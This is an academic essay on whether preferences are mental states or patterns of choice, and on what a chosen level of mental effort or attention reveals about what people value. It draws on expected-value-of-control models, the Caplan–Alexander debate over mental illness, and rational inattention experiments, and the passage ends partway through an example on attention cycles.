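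Beck seems right that the rules agree about which features matter, but an economist might follow Thoma's rule without knowing any motives. He could notice that the woman drinks tea whenever she has a meeting and add meetings to his descriptions. He would have trouble in new circumstances, however. Hausman imagines her choosing tea on a day without meetings because she has a sore throat. This would surprise anyone who had only her record of meetings, but someone who knew what she wanted from a hot drink might have expected it.

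Thoma also uses the problem of description to object to mentalism, because decision theory divides options so finely that people rarely have attitudes to them. The woman wants coffee because she likes the taste, and she has probably never formed a preference for coffee-on-a-morning-without-an-important-meeting. Hausman replies that her actual choices are no more finely divided, since she only drinks coffee one day and tea the next. He regards rankings that never vary with context as an idealisation that is harmless when the relevant context stays fixed. Beck adds that a mental state need not be conscious. Whatever makes the woman switch to tea before meetings is also present in her on other days, and a mentalist can call that her preference.

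The remaining definition of preference is Thoma's, on which someone prefers one option to another if she does or would choose it. Hausman questions the word "would". He has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, so his actual choices can't determine which he prefers. An economist who says he would choose the toast is saying that he now has a disposition to choose it if he believed he could have either. Hausman thinks a disposition that depends on belief in this way simply is a mental preference.

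### Dispositions with many causes

Guala agrees with Hausman that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, but denies that they are always mental. People knew that salt dissolves in water long before chemists could say how, and the knowledge was useful without the chemistry. Guala writes the general form as

circumstances [+ causal basis] → behaviour,

where the brackets mean that someone who cites the disposition leaves the causal basis unspecified.

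The causal basis of a preference can vary even within one person. Guala imagines that Tony once got sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has since refused it three times. The first time, his stomach turned. The second time, he felt nothing but remembered the illness and decided against it. The third time, he refused out of habit, without thinking. It seems right to say that Tony had the same preference throughout, although a different process produced each refusal.

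The basis varies more between people and institutions. Suppose a buyer is comparing three cars. The first beats the second on comfort and speed, the second beats the third on comfort and price, and the third beats the first on speed and price. If she saves effort by always picking the car in each pair that wins on more counts, her preferences form a cycle. A hiring committee can form the same cycle over three candidates, even when each member ranks them consistently, if the rules require majority votes on two candidates at a time. Getting the buyer to compare all three cars at once might break her cycle, but the university would have to change its voting rules to break the committee's. Guala therefore assigns the explanation of preferences to "sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

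Hausman has accepted this point and now presents his mentalism as an account of human preferences only. The remaining disagreement is partly about the meaning of "mental". Dietrich and List are sympathetic to functionalism, the view that a state is mental if it plays the right role, such as motivating action, whatever it is made of. On that view, a committee's preferences could count as mental too. Guala objects that this stretches the word beyond anything psychologists study, and no single science seems likely to explain the preferences of people, crabs and committees.

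In Molière's joke, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Appealing to this disposition rules out that the patient fell asleep only because he was tired, though Guala accepts that it is useless to someone who wants to know how opium works. Tony's preference for Vesuvio, also a disposition, explains more. Together with his belief that Vesuvio is closed, it explains why he is at Bella Napoli. It also implies that he would leave for Vesuvio if he heard in time that it was open, which no one would expect from his visit to Bella Napoli alone.

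### Do economists need preferences to be real?

Dietrich and List argue for mentalism from the practice of science. They observe that the best theories of choice contain functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs. In any normal science, they say, people should provisionally treat as real whatever their best theories need in order to be true, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. This is why physicists accept electrons, which nobody observes directly. They take economics to be a normal science, and conclude that economists should provisionally accept preferences and beliefs as real.

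They think this affects how economists work. The party guest who would not take the last apple may be following a norm of politeness, seeking his host's approval, or ranking apples differently depending on what else is on the tray. A mentalist treats these as rival explanations and looks for evidence to tell them apart, perhaps by asking him. Gul and Pesendorfer would treat them as a single theory if they predicted the same choices in every possible case. As Dietrich and List present it, Gul and Pesendorfer's case rests on the premise that economics is the science of choice behaviour, so a difference that never affects choice is no concern of economists.

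Economists can draw the boundary of their subject there, but that doesn't show that nothing lies beyond it. Gul and Pesendorfer also want economic theories to represent agents as maximising something, at least ideally, but whether people do so looks like a question for research. Herbert Simon, for example, proposed that people often stop at the first option that is good enough. However, the three explanations of the guest's behaviour probably do imply different choices in some situations, such as when he eats alone, and Gul and Pesendorfer could use those choices to tell the explanations apart. Dietrich and List themselves accept that the dispute is mainly metaphysical in the simplest cases, where nothing is uncertain and choices fit exactly one ranking.

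Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, offers a more modest defence of the behavioural reading. He agrees with the mentalists that preferences in the everyday sense are more than patterns of choice, and he rejects the rule that only choices count as evidence. He defends only a claim about what economists mean. When they say that Eve weakly prefers lobster to steak (she likes it at least as much), they mean that in at least one circumstance she would choose lobster when steak is also on the menu. Clarke thinks talk of preferences can be shorthand for choices even though preferences are not choices, just as a blue line on a map can stand for a motorway.

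He illustrates this with an imaginary study of soft drinks. Researchers find that they can predict a man called Conor's choices by giving x cans of Coke and y cans of Pepsi the score

⅔ ln(x) + ⅓ ln(y)

and assuming that he takes the higher-scoring bundle. So he would take eight Cokes and one Pepsi (about 1.39) over three of each (1.10), and three of each over one Coke and eight Pepsis (0.69). For another subject, Rose, the weights are ¼ and ¾, which reverses the order. Suppose the researchers then discover that the response of a person's skin while drinking Coke predicts these weights. They can use skin responses to improve the model, although it describes nothing but choices. But if a psychologist complains that people seldom choose what they most strongly desire, the researchers can ignore her, because they never claimed to be describing desires.

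Clarke's case for the shorthand reading rests on the aims of economists. One central aim is to describe how prices, incomes and taxes affect what people choose. A scientist may reasonably accept a model for one purpose and reject it for another, as a physicist accepts a frictionless model of a slope without believing that the slope has no friction. Clarke imagines a man, Adam, who compulsively buys kitchenware that he neither needs nor enjoys. A model in which Adam likes kitchenware may predict his spending well. An economist should accept that model for working out how a sales tax would affect his spending, but not for understanding him.

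This gives behaviourists a way to reject premise 2, that economists explain choices by citing preferences. If Conor buys less Coke this month because its price has risen, the price rise explains the change. He still spends two thirds of his fixed budget for the two drinks on Coke, but that now buys fewer cans. The weights ⅔ and ⅓ describe this response, and economists need not say that they cause it.

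Clarke's defence also shows where the argument from scientific practice is weak. Economists can state the theory of consumer demand entirely in terms of what people would choose, so accepting the theory does not commit anyone to mental preferences. But Clarke defends only the definition of preferences. He leaves aside expectations and knowledge, and with them Hausman's argument from belief, so he has no reply to the case of Tony and Vincent. His definition also relies on the mental states it leaves out of economics. It counts only what Eve would choose in circumstances where her everyday preferences stay the same, and Clarke acknowledges that it therefore cannot reduce preferences to choices.

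### Explaining without causes

Vredenburgh thinks the circularity objection depends on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject in favor of a unificationist account. On such accounts, which Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher developed in the 1970s and 1980s, a theory explains facts by deriving many of them from a few patterns of reasoning. One ranking of coffee, bread and tea might let us derive what the shopper buys at hundreds of combinations of price and income. The ranking would then explain why she bought coffee on Tuesday by showing how that purchase fits with her others, and it wouldn't have to cause any of them. Vredenburgh uses the same account to answer the complaint that revealed preference theory provides no causal explanations.

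This improves on "she chose it because she chose it", but it may not favour behaviourism. A harbourmaster can compress years of tide records into a short formula without knowing that the moon pulls on the sea. A unificationist will say that Newton explained the tides better because his theory also covers the planets. By the same standard, a theory of preference is better if it covers more than choices. In another of Guala's examples, Tony gives nothing towards the neighbourhood Christmas fair because he expects nobody else to give, and he is sorry there will be no fair. Vince gives nothing because he hates Christmas fairs. If both men have mental preferences, the same facts about them explain why neither gives, why Tony is sorry, and why he would pay if his neighbours did. A behaviourist can connect Tony's refusal with what he would do if others paid, but has no obvious way to connect either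 with his regret.

Some behaviourists have tried to show that preferences can be causes by appealing to the interventionist account of causation, on which one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. Beck tests this with a standard assumption of decision theory, that someone who prefers coffee to tea will also prefer a coin toss for coffee to the same toss for tea. If preferences are choices, an intervention on her preference must change her choice and nothing else, as when someone pushes her hand so that she picks up the tea. But there is no reason to think she would then choose the coin toss for tea, because whatever made her want coffee is still there. An intervention on her liking for coffee, by contrast, would change both choices. Her two choices therefore seem to have a common cause, rather than one producing the other.

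Beck also thinks that behaviourists lose a kind of explanation that mentalists can give. Suppose an observer sees the coffee drinker only on days without meetings and assigns her a ranking that always puts coffee above tea. The ranking accurately summarises what he saw. But as a description of whatever produces her choices, it is wrong, because it rules out her choosing tea, as she would before a meeting. For Beck, mental preferences explain a choice partly by ruling out some of the processes that might have produced it. The example counts against someone who identifies preferences with actual choices, but not against Clarke, who also includes the choices a person would make in circumstances that never arise, and so would also call the ranking wrong.

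Beck concludes that the recent defences of behaviourism fail, though he would keep the techniques for inferring preferences from choices as long as economists add other evidence. He seems right about the identity claim, but most of his criticism does not undermine Clarke's narrower claim about what economists mean, at least for models in which beliefs play no part.

### Is effort a preference, or evidence of one?

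A student who can decide how hard to work on statistics is making a choice, so on any of these accounts she can have preferences about effort. On Clarke's reading, she prefers three hours of study to ten if she would choose three when she could do either. An economist could use this preference to predict how her hours would respond to a cash prize for good marks. Whether she cares about the exam is a question about preferences in the everyday sense, and her hours are only part of the evidence.

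Hausman's account makes her effort both a preference and evidence of one. She ranks amounts of study, and that ranking depends on how she ranks good marks, free evenings and mental strain, and on what she thinks another hour would achieve. An observer therefore has to know her beliefs to treat her three hours as evidence of how much she values the exam. She may have stopped at three hours because she wrongly thought that the exam covered just four chapters and needed no more work. If she wrongly thinks that she will fail whatever she does, she may not study at all, however badly she wants to pass. Thoma would describe these options as "three hours, which is enough" and "three hours, which is useless", so a classmate who studied for as long with a different belief would have made a different choice.

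Guala adds that an action expresses a preference only if it would change with the incentives. He thinks that laboratory mice have preferences because the amount of work they will do for different kinds of water varies systematically with how much is required. A cocaine habit that no price could change would fall outside the theory of choice. Likewise, a student's effort expresses a preference only if it would change with the stakes or the difficulty. If she lies awake going over statistics problems, and would do so however little the exam counted, her thinking doesn't show how much she values the exam.

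The effort someone puts into a choice also affects what the choice reveals. The car buyer's preferences formed a circle because she was avoiding the effort of weighing comfort against speed and price. Guala treats the circle as a genuine set of preferences caused by a mental shortcut. But what she chose after thinking it over would reveal more about what she values in a car.

Mental effort is an awkward case for strict behaviourists because what the agent chooses is itself mental. Anyone can see the bag of coffee a shopper has bought, but not the amount of attention the student has chosen to give. Clarke can accept this, since he denies that economists can observe choices without psychological theory, and he would accept a brain recording as evidence of what she chose. Gul and Pesendorfer allow only choices as evidence, so they would have to count her hours at the desk, even though she could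 spend those hours daydreaming.

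## What does a chosen level of mental effort reveal?

If the student chooses how hard to work, she is presumably weighing what the work might achieve against its drawbacks for her. An observer who knew how she weighed them could try to infer her values from her effort. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, describe this weighing mathematically. They wanted to explain what the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex does, a region near the midline of the frontal lobes that becomes active in demanding tasks. They proposed that it estimates how much cognitive control is worth exerting. Their account of the calculation could be right even if the calculation happens elsewhere in the brain.

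Cognitive control is what lets a person pursue a goal despite distractions and habits. In the Stroop task, for example, a person might see the word "green" printed in red and have to name the colour of the ink. People read words automatically, so saying "red" takes control. More control makes a correct answer more likely, but Shenhav and colleagues think that control also has a cost, which rises with its intensity. They point out that people avoid tasks that demand more control, and will even give up rewards to do so. People also do better at the Stroop task when the pay is higher, as Musslick, Cohen and Shenhav (2018) note in *Estimating the costs of cognitive control from task performance*, so they must have used less control than they could have when the pay was lower.

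Call the amount of control u, the chance of success at that level P(u), and the value of success V. If failure is worth nothing, the expected value of control is

EVC(u) = P(u) × V − Cost(u).

(In the full version, the first term adds up the values of all the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.) The theory holds that a person picks the u that makes this as large as possible. At that point a little more effort would add exactly as much cost as expected benefit. In symbols,

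Cost′(u) = P′(u) × V,

where the dash means the rate at which something changes as effort rises.

Effort therefore depends on how much it changes the chance of success, P′(u), not on how likely success is. If a student is certain to pass or certain to fail whatever she does, P′(u) is zero and her best choice is to make no effort.

V also depends on how much the person discounts the future. Shenhav and colleagues define the value of an outcome as its immediate reward plus the value of what the person can do afterwards, with that future value multiplied by a discount factor between zero and one. Suppose that passing gives the student satisfaction worth 1 and admits her to a course worth 10. If her discount factor is 0.9, passing is worth 10 to her tonight, but if it is 0.3, passing is worth only 4. So two students who care equally about the course may put very different values on passing.

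### One level of effort, two unknowns

Suppose that Nina and Ruth are each trying to solve a puzzle. Effort runs from 0 to 1 and equals the chance of solving it, so P(u) = u. The cost of effort is ku², where k is larger for someone who finds concentrating harder. Each woman then maximises uV − ku², and the best effort is the one at which V = 2ku, which means that

u = V / 2k.

Solving the puzzle is worth 4 to Nina, so her V is 4. Her k is also 4, and she chooses an effort of 0.5. Ruth cares twice as much about the puzzle, with a V of 8, but finds concentrating twice as hard, with a k of 8, so she also chooses 0.5. An observer who knows the theory and the exact shape of the cost curve still has one equation with two unknowns, so he can infer only that V and k are equal.

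The observer can work out both women's values and their k's by offering a reward of known size. Suppose he promises each woman £2 for solving the puzzle, and a pound is worth 1 to both of them. Nina's effort rises to (4 + 2)/8 = 0.75, while Ruth's rises only to (8 + 2)/16 = 0.625. The £2 adds 2/(2k) to each woman's effort. It added 0.25 to Nina's, so her k must be 4, and 0.125 to Ruth's, so hers must be 8. Both chose an effort of 0.5 before the offer, so the puzzle is worth 4 to Nina and 8 to Ruth, even though Ruth responded less to the reward.

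But he had to assume that £2 means the same to both of them. If Ruth is poorer than Nina and cares twice as much about each pound, the reward is worth 4 to her, and she also chooses (8 + 4)/16 = 0.75. A different reward won't help, because all of Ruth's numbers are now double Nina's, so the 2s cancel and her effort matches Nina's at every amount.

The observer can learn from the women's choices that solving the puzzle is worth £4 to each of them. He then knows how the puzzle compares with the other things Ruth wants, but not whether it matters more to her than to Nina, and he couldn't find out from more choices of the same kind. A defender of the identity claim, on which values are nothing but patterns of choice, would say that there is no further fact to discover. But when people say that a student doesn't care about her exam, they are often comparing her with her classmates.

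So far the observer has also been able to see how hard each woman was trying, but usually he sees only results. Suppose a third woman, Olga, has had less practice at puzzles, so each unit of effort gives her half the chance of success it gives Ruth. She values the puzzle at 8, as Ruth does, but finds concentrating much easier, with a k of 2. She makes an effort of 1 without the reward and 1.25 with it (1 is not her limit). Her chances of success are therefore 0.5 and 0.625, the same as Ruth's. An observer who counted only solved puzzles could not tell that Ruth was more practised than Olga but found concentrating harder.

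### A cost known only from the effort

Critics argue that inferring values from choices is circular, and inferring them from effort adds a second circularity. The observer explains an agent's low effort by saying that the effort was burdensome, but the only evidence that it was burdensome is that the agent made little effort.

Suppose the student's effort is 0.1 on the same scale. By the equation, her k must be 5 if passing is worth 1 to her, and 500 if it is worth 100. Both accounts fit her effort perfectly, so an observer is free to choose either. If he may also give her a different k every evening, he can fit any record of her studying to any positive value of passing he likes.

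He can give up some of this freedom by assuming that her cost curve stays the same from one evening to the next. The theory then implies that a bigger reward for passing the exam cannot lead her to choose an effort that makes passing less likely, whatever the exam is worth to her and whatever shape the curve has. Economists have derived more demanding tests of this kind for attention. But if her behaviour meets such a test, that shows only that some combination of value and cost fits it, and many others may fit too.

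Cohen and Shenhav, who helped develop the theory, worked with Sebastian Musslick to test how well an experimenter could recover people's costs from their performance. They simulated 100 people and set each one's true costs, so that they could compare these with the estimates. Each simulated person performed a task for rewards ranging from nothing to $1 in one-cent steps. Following the equation, the experimenter converts each person's accuracy into a level of control, then multiplies the rate at which accuracy rises with control at that level by the value of a correct answer. This gives the marginal cost at that level, and adding up the marginal costs gives the whole cost curve.

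Musslick and colleagues found that the procedure estimated effort costs almost perfectly when the experimenter knew everything else about each person. The slope between true and estimated costs, which would be 1 for an exact match, was 0.9997 when costs rose exponentially with effort, 0.953 when they rose quadratically, and 0.995 when they rose linearly.

"Everything else" covers three things: how automatic the task is for the person (how well she can do it without control), how much she cares about money, and how much she values a correct answer when nobody pays for it. The third is close to what the student's observers are arguing about. Musslick and colleagues next let these vary while the experimenter still assumed they were the same for everyone. They simulated two people, with cost parameters of 2 and 3, and found that a large enough mistake about any of the three could make the experimenter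 rank the two people in the wrong order.

In the puzzle example, suppose that Nina is rich and a pound is worth only 0.4 to her, while it is worth 1 to Ruth. The £2 reward then raises Nina's effort by 0.1 and Ruth's by 0.125. An observer who assumes that a pound is worth the same to both will calculate a k of 10 for Nina and 8 for Ruth. He will conclude that Nina finds thinking harder, when she finds it half as hard as Ruth does.

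Similar errors can affect whole populations. In another set of simulations, the correlation between true and estimated effort costs fell as people varied more in ways the experimenter ignored, and it fell fastest when they varied in how automatic the task was. Musslick and colleagues also simulated people who did two different tasks and whose effort costs in the two were unrelated. The estimated costs were correlated anyway if the same people found both tasks automatic, or if the same people valued money highly in both. So when psychologists find that people who avoid effort in one task also avoid it in another, the reason may be a general indifference to small payments rather than a general dislike of thinking.

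These results are probably optimistic, as Musslick and colleagues say, because they measured the simulated people's performance without any noise. The simulated people also followed the theory exactly, which real people may not. More encouragingly, an experimenter is more likely to rank two people's costs correctly if the one with the higher cost is also less practised and less motivated, because all the errors then go in the same direction. But the student's observers disagree about a different case, in which she may have a high cost and care a great deal.

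### Estimating the cost some other way

Musslick and colleagues recommend holding the other variables constant or measuring them separately, for example by training everyone until the task is equally automatic, or by recording how their brains respond to rewards that don't depend on performance. They also suggest estimating the cost of control without measuring effort. On one theory, control is costly because the brain uses the same representations for many tasks and so can't perform several demanding ones at once. If so, a researcher might predict how costly a task is from how much its representations overlap with those of other tasks.

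Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, propose another source for the cost. In their model, a person has a default policy, a set of probabilities for what she will do if she makes no special effort. Departing from it has a cost that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. She chooses the probabilities that maximise expected reward minus this cost. Piray and Daw introduced the cost to explain how a brain could plan many steps ahead without an impossible amount of computation, but it also gives a reason why some actions take effort.

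In their example, the default is to choose A and B equally often, A brings the greater reward, and the best compromise is to choose A 73% of the time. The same formula implies that someone whose default was to choose A 10% of the time would choose it about 23% of the time for the same rewards. If A is studying and B is looking at a phone, the second person would study less than a third as often as the first, even though studying is worth as much to both of them.

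This would let an observer estimate the student's cost from her habits before he looked at the two weeks in question. But he would learn her habits from earlier evenings. If she picked up her phone habit because she had never cared about her schoolwork, he would count her indifference as a cost. He would also need to know how heavily the cost weighs against reward, which the model doesn't specify. Even so, he would be using earlier evenings to predict later ones, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

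### Does not trying mean not caring?

People often infer that someone who does not try does not care, which in the theory's terms means inferring a low V from a low u. The inference is sound if k and P′(u) are ordinary, and sometimes an observer has good reason to think they are. If the student got through last year's statistics course without strain, and she knows that a few more evenings would raise her mark, her three hours are fairly strong evidence that she doesn't much want a better mark. According to the theory, the three hours would not be strong evidence without this background.

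A more sophisticated version of the argument relies on something the person has failed to do even though it would take little effort. Suppose the university has put ten years of past papers online, with answers. Working through one takes an hour and would help the student more than rereading her notes, which she did for three hours. The observer argues that she says she wants a good mark but won't spend even one hour on a past paper, so a good mark must be worth less to her than an hour's work. This seems to solve the problem of not knowing how hard she finds statistics, since even if she finds it very hard, an hour of it can't be that bad.

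But the argument assumes that she knows the papers are there, that she believes they would help, and that the observer hasn't overlooked a reason for her to avoid them. She might, for example, dread finding out how little she knows. The argument also assumes that she looks for the most efficient way to get what she wants. Most people don't, even when they want something very much. They do what their friends do, or what they did last time. Someone who revises by rereading notes has still tried, even though the method is poor.

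A defender can reply that dread and habit are burdens like any others, and that she values the mark less than she minds the hour, the dread and the trouble of changing her routine combined. That is probably true, but she could still value the mark a great deal. The defender has protected his argument by adding whatever burdens are needed to explain what she did.

The argument gets stronger the longer she goes without using the papers. If they had been on the front page of the course website all year, her lecturer had recommended them every week, and her friends had all improved by using them, ignorance and inertia would explain less. Even then, the observer should conclude only that she cares about the mark less than she claims, or less than she cares about avoiding the papers, and not that she doesn't care about it at all.

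### The gun to the head

The economist Bryan Caplan has applied a similar argument to psychiatric diagnoses. His paper *The Economics of Szasz* (2006) builds on the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz's view that mental illness is a myth. Economists explain what a person does by her preferences and her constraints. Caplan thinks that physical illness tightens the constraints, so someone with influenza can't walk as far in a day as before. He argues that most mental illness is instead an unusual preference. In a post for Econlib (2018), he described the difference between physical and mental illness as one between what you are able to do and what you want to do. In his view, an alcoholic strongly prefers drink to other goods, and a person with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) strongly dislikes work and has a strong taste for variety.

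For unclear cases, Caplan proposes the Gun-to-the-Head Test, which asks whether incentives alone can change what a person does. If an alcoholic would stop drinking at gunpoint, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. A paralysed man would not walk at gunpoint, so his problem is a constraint. If the gun makes no difference, Caplan concludes only that it is highly likely, though not certain, that the person is being asked to do the impossible. He adds that much milder incentives often work. Users of hard drugs buy noticeably less when the price rises, and many heavy users give up for moderate sums in treatment programmes that pay them to abstain.

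The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has been arguing with Caplan about this since *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (Alexander, 2015). He described two people who each spend a week missing work, struggling to concentrate, and lying in bed. Alice has ADHD and depression. Bob is an executive who normally works fourteen hours a day and trains for marathons, but this week he has flu. Caplan attributes Alice's behaviour to her preferences and Bob's to his constraints. Alexander objected that nothing in the behaviour distinguishes them, so Caplan must be relying on what he already believes about the causes.

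Caplan answered in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* that flu changes both what people can do and what they want to do. When he is ill, he can't lift as much weight as usual, and he doesn't feel like lifting any. Alexander replied in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020) that being unable to lift weights isn't why anyone minds having flu. He offered a clearer example from his own experience, a form of shingles that causes intense itching without a rash. He scratched constantly, but he would have stopped at gunpoint. By Caplan's test, shingles gave him a preference for scratching, and a migraine would be a preference for lying in a dark room and groaning.

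Alexander also used numbers to show how little we can infer from the gun example. Alice has looked forward to her child's wedding for years, and her wish to go has a strength of 100. On the wedding day she gets a migraine, which gives her an urge of strength 200 to stay in her room, so she misses the wedding and is miserable about it. If someone had threatened to shoot her unless she went, her fear of death, at 9,999, would have outweighed the migraine. She would have gone at gunpoint, but that doesn't show that she was indifferent to the wedding or that the migraine was mild. An observer could infer only that the migraine counted for more than the wedding and less than her life.

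The same thing happens with the puzzle. Suppose someone threatens Nina and Ruth with a loss worth 1,000 if they fail. Both will make the greatest effort they can, as they would for any threat worth 8 or more. Both pass Caplan's test, and the observer learns that neither was already doing her best. He doesn't learn which of them cares more about the puzzle or which finds thinking harder, though he could learn both from a £2 reward (as long as a pound was worth the same to each). A very large incentive outweighs the quantities he wants to measure. To find out how bad the migraine was for Alice, he would have to look for the smallest incentive that got her to the wedding, and he would then know only the difference between how bad the migraine was and how much she valued going.

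Under Caplan's own model of ADHD, people who have it may still care about their work. A strong dislike of work is a high effort cost, which raises k in the equation and leaves V unchanged. Caplan counts this dislike as a preference because it affects what a person chooses rather than what she can do, which is reasonable in the broad sense of "preference" that economists use. But if the student has ADHD and Caplan is right about what it is, then the sympathetic observer is also right that she may want to pass as much as anyone.

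Caplan does make one remark that suggests a low V. He observes that nobody accuses a boy with ADHD of forgetting to play video games. The boy can evidently pay attention to something, so perhaps he forgets his homework because he doesn't care about it. This is better evidence than the gun because it compares the same boy on different tasks. It would be decisive if paying attention were equally hard for him in both, but a game rewards him every few seconds and may hold his attention with hardly any control, while homework does neither. Musslick and colleagues allow that the cost of control may differ between kinds of task. If it does, an observer can learn little from the boy's gaming about how hard he finds it to attend to homework.

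Alexander later objects to the distinction between preferences and constraints. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, he imagines that he can normally run about 5 km. A demon threatens to kill him unless he runs another kilometre, and he manages it. The demon repeats the threat, and he runs a seventh kilometre in great pain. The demon then threatens his family as well and offers him $1 million. He reaches 7.1 km but collapses at 7.2 km. Caplan seems to have to say that Alexander merely preferred not to run 7.1 km but was unable to run 7.2 km. Alexander thinks he faced the same difficulty throughout, and that it eventually became too great for any incentive to overcome.

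The theory of effort supports him here. If each increase in effort is more burdensome than the last, then beyond some level no realistic reward is worth it, and a constraint is just a burden that nothing outweighs. Caplan could accept this and still say that most cases fall clearly on one side or the other. He has said that the grey areas look small to him, and that "wanted to" and "had to" between them cover everything a person does. But for someone judging the student, nearly everything of interest falls on the side he calls preference. She could study more than three hours, and the observers want to know how hard that would be for her.

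Alexander also doubts that Caplan would accept a failed test. Some people with severe depression shoot themselves, which looks like choosing the gun over a normal life, and some people in a psychotic state go on attacking police officers who are about to shoot them. If Caplan replied that these people preferred to die, Alexander argues, he might as well say that a paralysed person could walk but chooses not to. The circularity objection would succeed against that reply, but Caplan's published test does allow for failures, including paralysis and Alzheimer's disease. In *Mental Illness and Behaviorism*, Caplan also denies that he is reducing the mind to behaviour. He claims that strange preferences usually fit the facts better than illness does, so the evidence for the two explanations can at least be compared.

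Experiments on habits give another reason to distrust extreme incentives. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews studies in which people learn to work for a reward and to associate a signal with it, after which the experimenter makes the reward less attractive. In one study, smokers who had just had a cigarette worked less for cigarettes overall, but the signal for cigarettes spurred them on as much as before. In another, the experimenters made a lemonade taste foul and had people drink whatever they earned straight away, and the signal for that lemonade no longer spurred them on. Eder and Dignath conclude that a weak change in the reward's value leaves the signal's effect intact, while a strong one can suppress it. So even if a person's behaviour responds to a drastic change in the stakes, it may be a poor guide, on an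 ordinary day, to how much she values what she is working for.

### Goals and urges

Caplan and Alexander agree that most depressed people would rather not be depressed. Caplan describes this as a preference about preferences. Alexander thinks that using "preference" for both hides what matters. He calls the wants a person endorses "goals" and the wants she would rather not have "urges". In his account, she acts on whichever is stronger at the time. In one of his examples, an alcoholic's goal of staying sober for his family has a strength of 120 and his urge to drink has a strength of 180. He then gives $20,000 to a company that will return it only if he stays sober for a year, which adds 20 to the strength of his goal. His boss's threat to fire him adds another 20, and a therapist and a book on self-control together add 30, so he stays sober because the total of 190 now exceeds the urge's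 180.

The payment matters because it is also a choice. An observer who saw only the drinking would infer that the man preferred drink to his family. If the observer also saw him risk $20,000 to stop himself drinking, that would be evidence, of the kind Caplan trusts, that he wanted something else as well. The student might do the same on a smaller scale by giving her phone to a flatmate for the evening. That would be a reason to think the exam matters to her, even if she then spent the time staring out of the window.

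Caplan doubts that such conflicts are common. If they were, he argues, stickK, a company that helps people bind themselves to their goals, would be a technology giant, but it is tiny. This is an inefficiency argument of the same form as the one about past papers. But most people have never heard of stickK, and many who fight their own urges use cheaper means or see a doctor. Caplan quotes Alexander's estimate that about 95% of psychiatric outpatients go of their own free will, and asks in reply whether Alexander would react differently to a patient who said he was tired of his self-destructive preferences and wanted help. Perhaps not, but a patient who says that and turns up every week has given the observer a reason to think that his other behaviour doesn't show everything he values.

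## When can attention be tested as a choice?

The student's observers could see how long she sat at her desk, but not how attentive she was. Economists have looked for records of choices that would show attention without an eye-tracker or a brain scan. With such records, an observer could treat attention as another choice and test whether a person makes it consistently.

H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak explained in 1960 why ordinary choice data are not enough. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, quotes their example of a man who sometimes takes one of two desirable things and sometimes the other. He may have trouble perceiving how they differ, or he may see the differences and like the two almost equally. Block and Marschak called these causes "perceptibility" and "desirability". They thought an observer might have to separate them to predict what the man would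 do if only one of them changed. Clearer labels would make him more consistent only if his trouble was perceiving the differences. The same problem arises when choices are consistent. A person who takes an orange when there is also an apple has shown a preference for oranges only if she noticed the apple.

In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) infer both preference and attention from ordinary choices by assuming that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change what else she notices. Suppose a shopper takes coffee from a shelf of coffee, bread and tea, but takes bread when the tea has sold out. If she had never noticed the tea, its absence would not have changed her choice, so she must have noticed it. She still took coffee when tea was available, so she prefers coffee to tea. The inference depends on the assumption, which would be false if, for example,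 a half-empty shelf made everything on it easier to see.

### Choices with an answer key

Caplin recommends also recording the facts that the person was trying to find out. Suppose the student takes a true-or-false quiz. From her answers alone, an observer might learn that she ticked "true" 55% of the time. With the answer key, the observer can also see how often she ticked "true" when the statement was true and how often when it was false. If the two frequencies are equal, her answers had nothing to do with the facts. The further apart they are, the more she must have known.

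Economists call this state-dependent stochastic choice data, where the "state" is the relevant fact. Psychologists have collected it since 1834, when Ernst Weber gave people a weight in each hand, with the heavier one assigned at random, and asked which felt heavier. Economists took it up much later to test rational inattention, a theory that comes mostly from the economist Christopher Sims. According to this theory, a person gathers information only as far as the expected benefit justifies the effort.

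Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out exactly which records of this kind fit the theory. An earlier version of the paper (Caplin and Dean 2014) described experiments in which students at New York University looked at a screen with 100 balls, some red and some blue. They knew that either 49 or 51 were red, with equal probability, and won money for betting on the right number. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could have been right every time. On average, they bet on 49 in 75% of the cases where it was correct and in 38% of the cases where it wasn't.

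These two numbers show what the students knew when they bet. Since the two kinds of screen were equally common, the chance that there really were 49 red balls, given a bet on 49, was

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.38) ≈ 0.66.

Caplin and Dean call this a revealed posterior, where a posterior is a belief held after seeing the evidence. It is an average, so a student who bet on 49 may have been nearly certain on some screens and guessing on others, in which case she knew more than the average suggests. The observer can therefore treat the revealed posteriors as the minimum that students learned from looking at the screens.

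### Using what one knows

Caplin and Dean's theorem has two conditions. One, called "no improving action switches" and introduced earlier by Caplin and Daniel Martin, concerns how a person uses what she has learned. It requires that whenever she takes an action, no other available action has a higher expected payoff given her revealed posterior.

When either correct bet pays the same, this requires only that each bet be right at least half the time. The students' bets on 49 were right 66% of the time, so they pass. But suppose a correct bet on 49 paid $10, a correct bet on 51 paid $30, and a student's bets on 49 were still right 66% of the time. Those bets would earn her $6.60 on average. Switching them all to 51 would make her right only 34% of the time but earn her $10.20 on average. The effort of attention can't explain why she didn't switch, because she had already made that effort by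 the time she bet.

### The attention cycle

The other condition, no improving attention cycles, concerns how much a person chooses to learn. Testing it requires observing her in at least two different problems, and Caplin and Dean illustrate it with one pair.

Both problems have two equally likely states and two actions, each of which pays only in its own state. In one problem, the correct action pays 10 in one state and 20 in the other, and the person chooses it ⅔ of the time in each state. In the other problem, the correct action pays 10 in either state, and she chooses it ¾ of the time. This looks odd, because she learns less where there is more to gain. The table gives her expected payoff in each problem at each level of accuracy, before any cost of attention.

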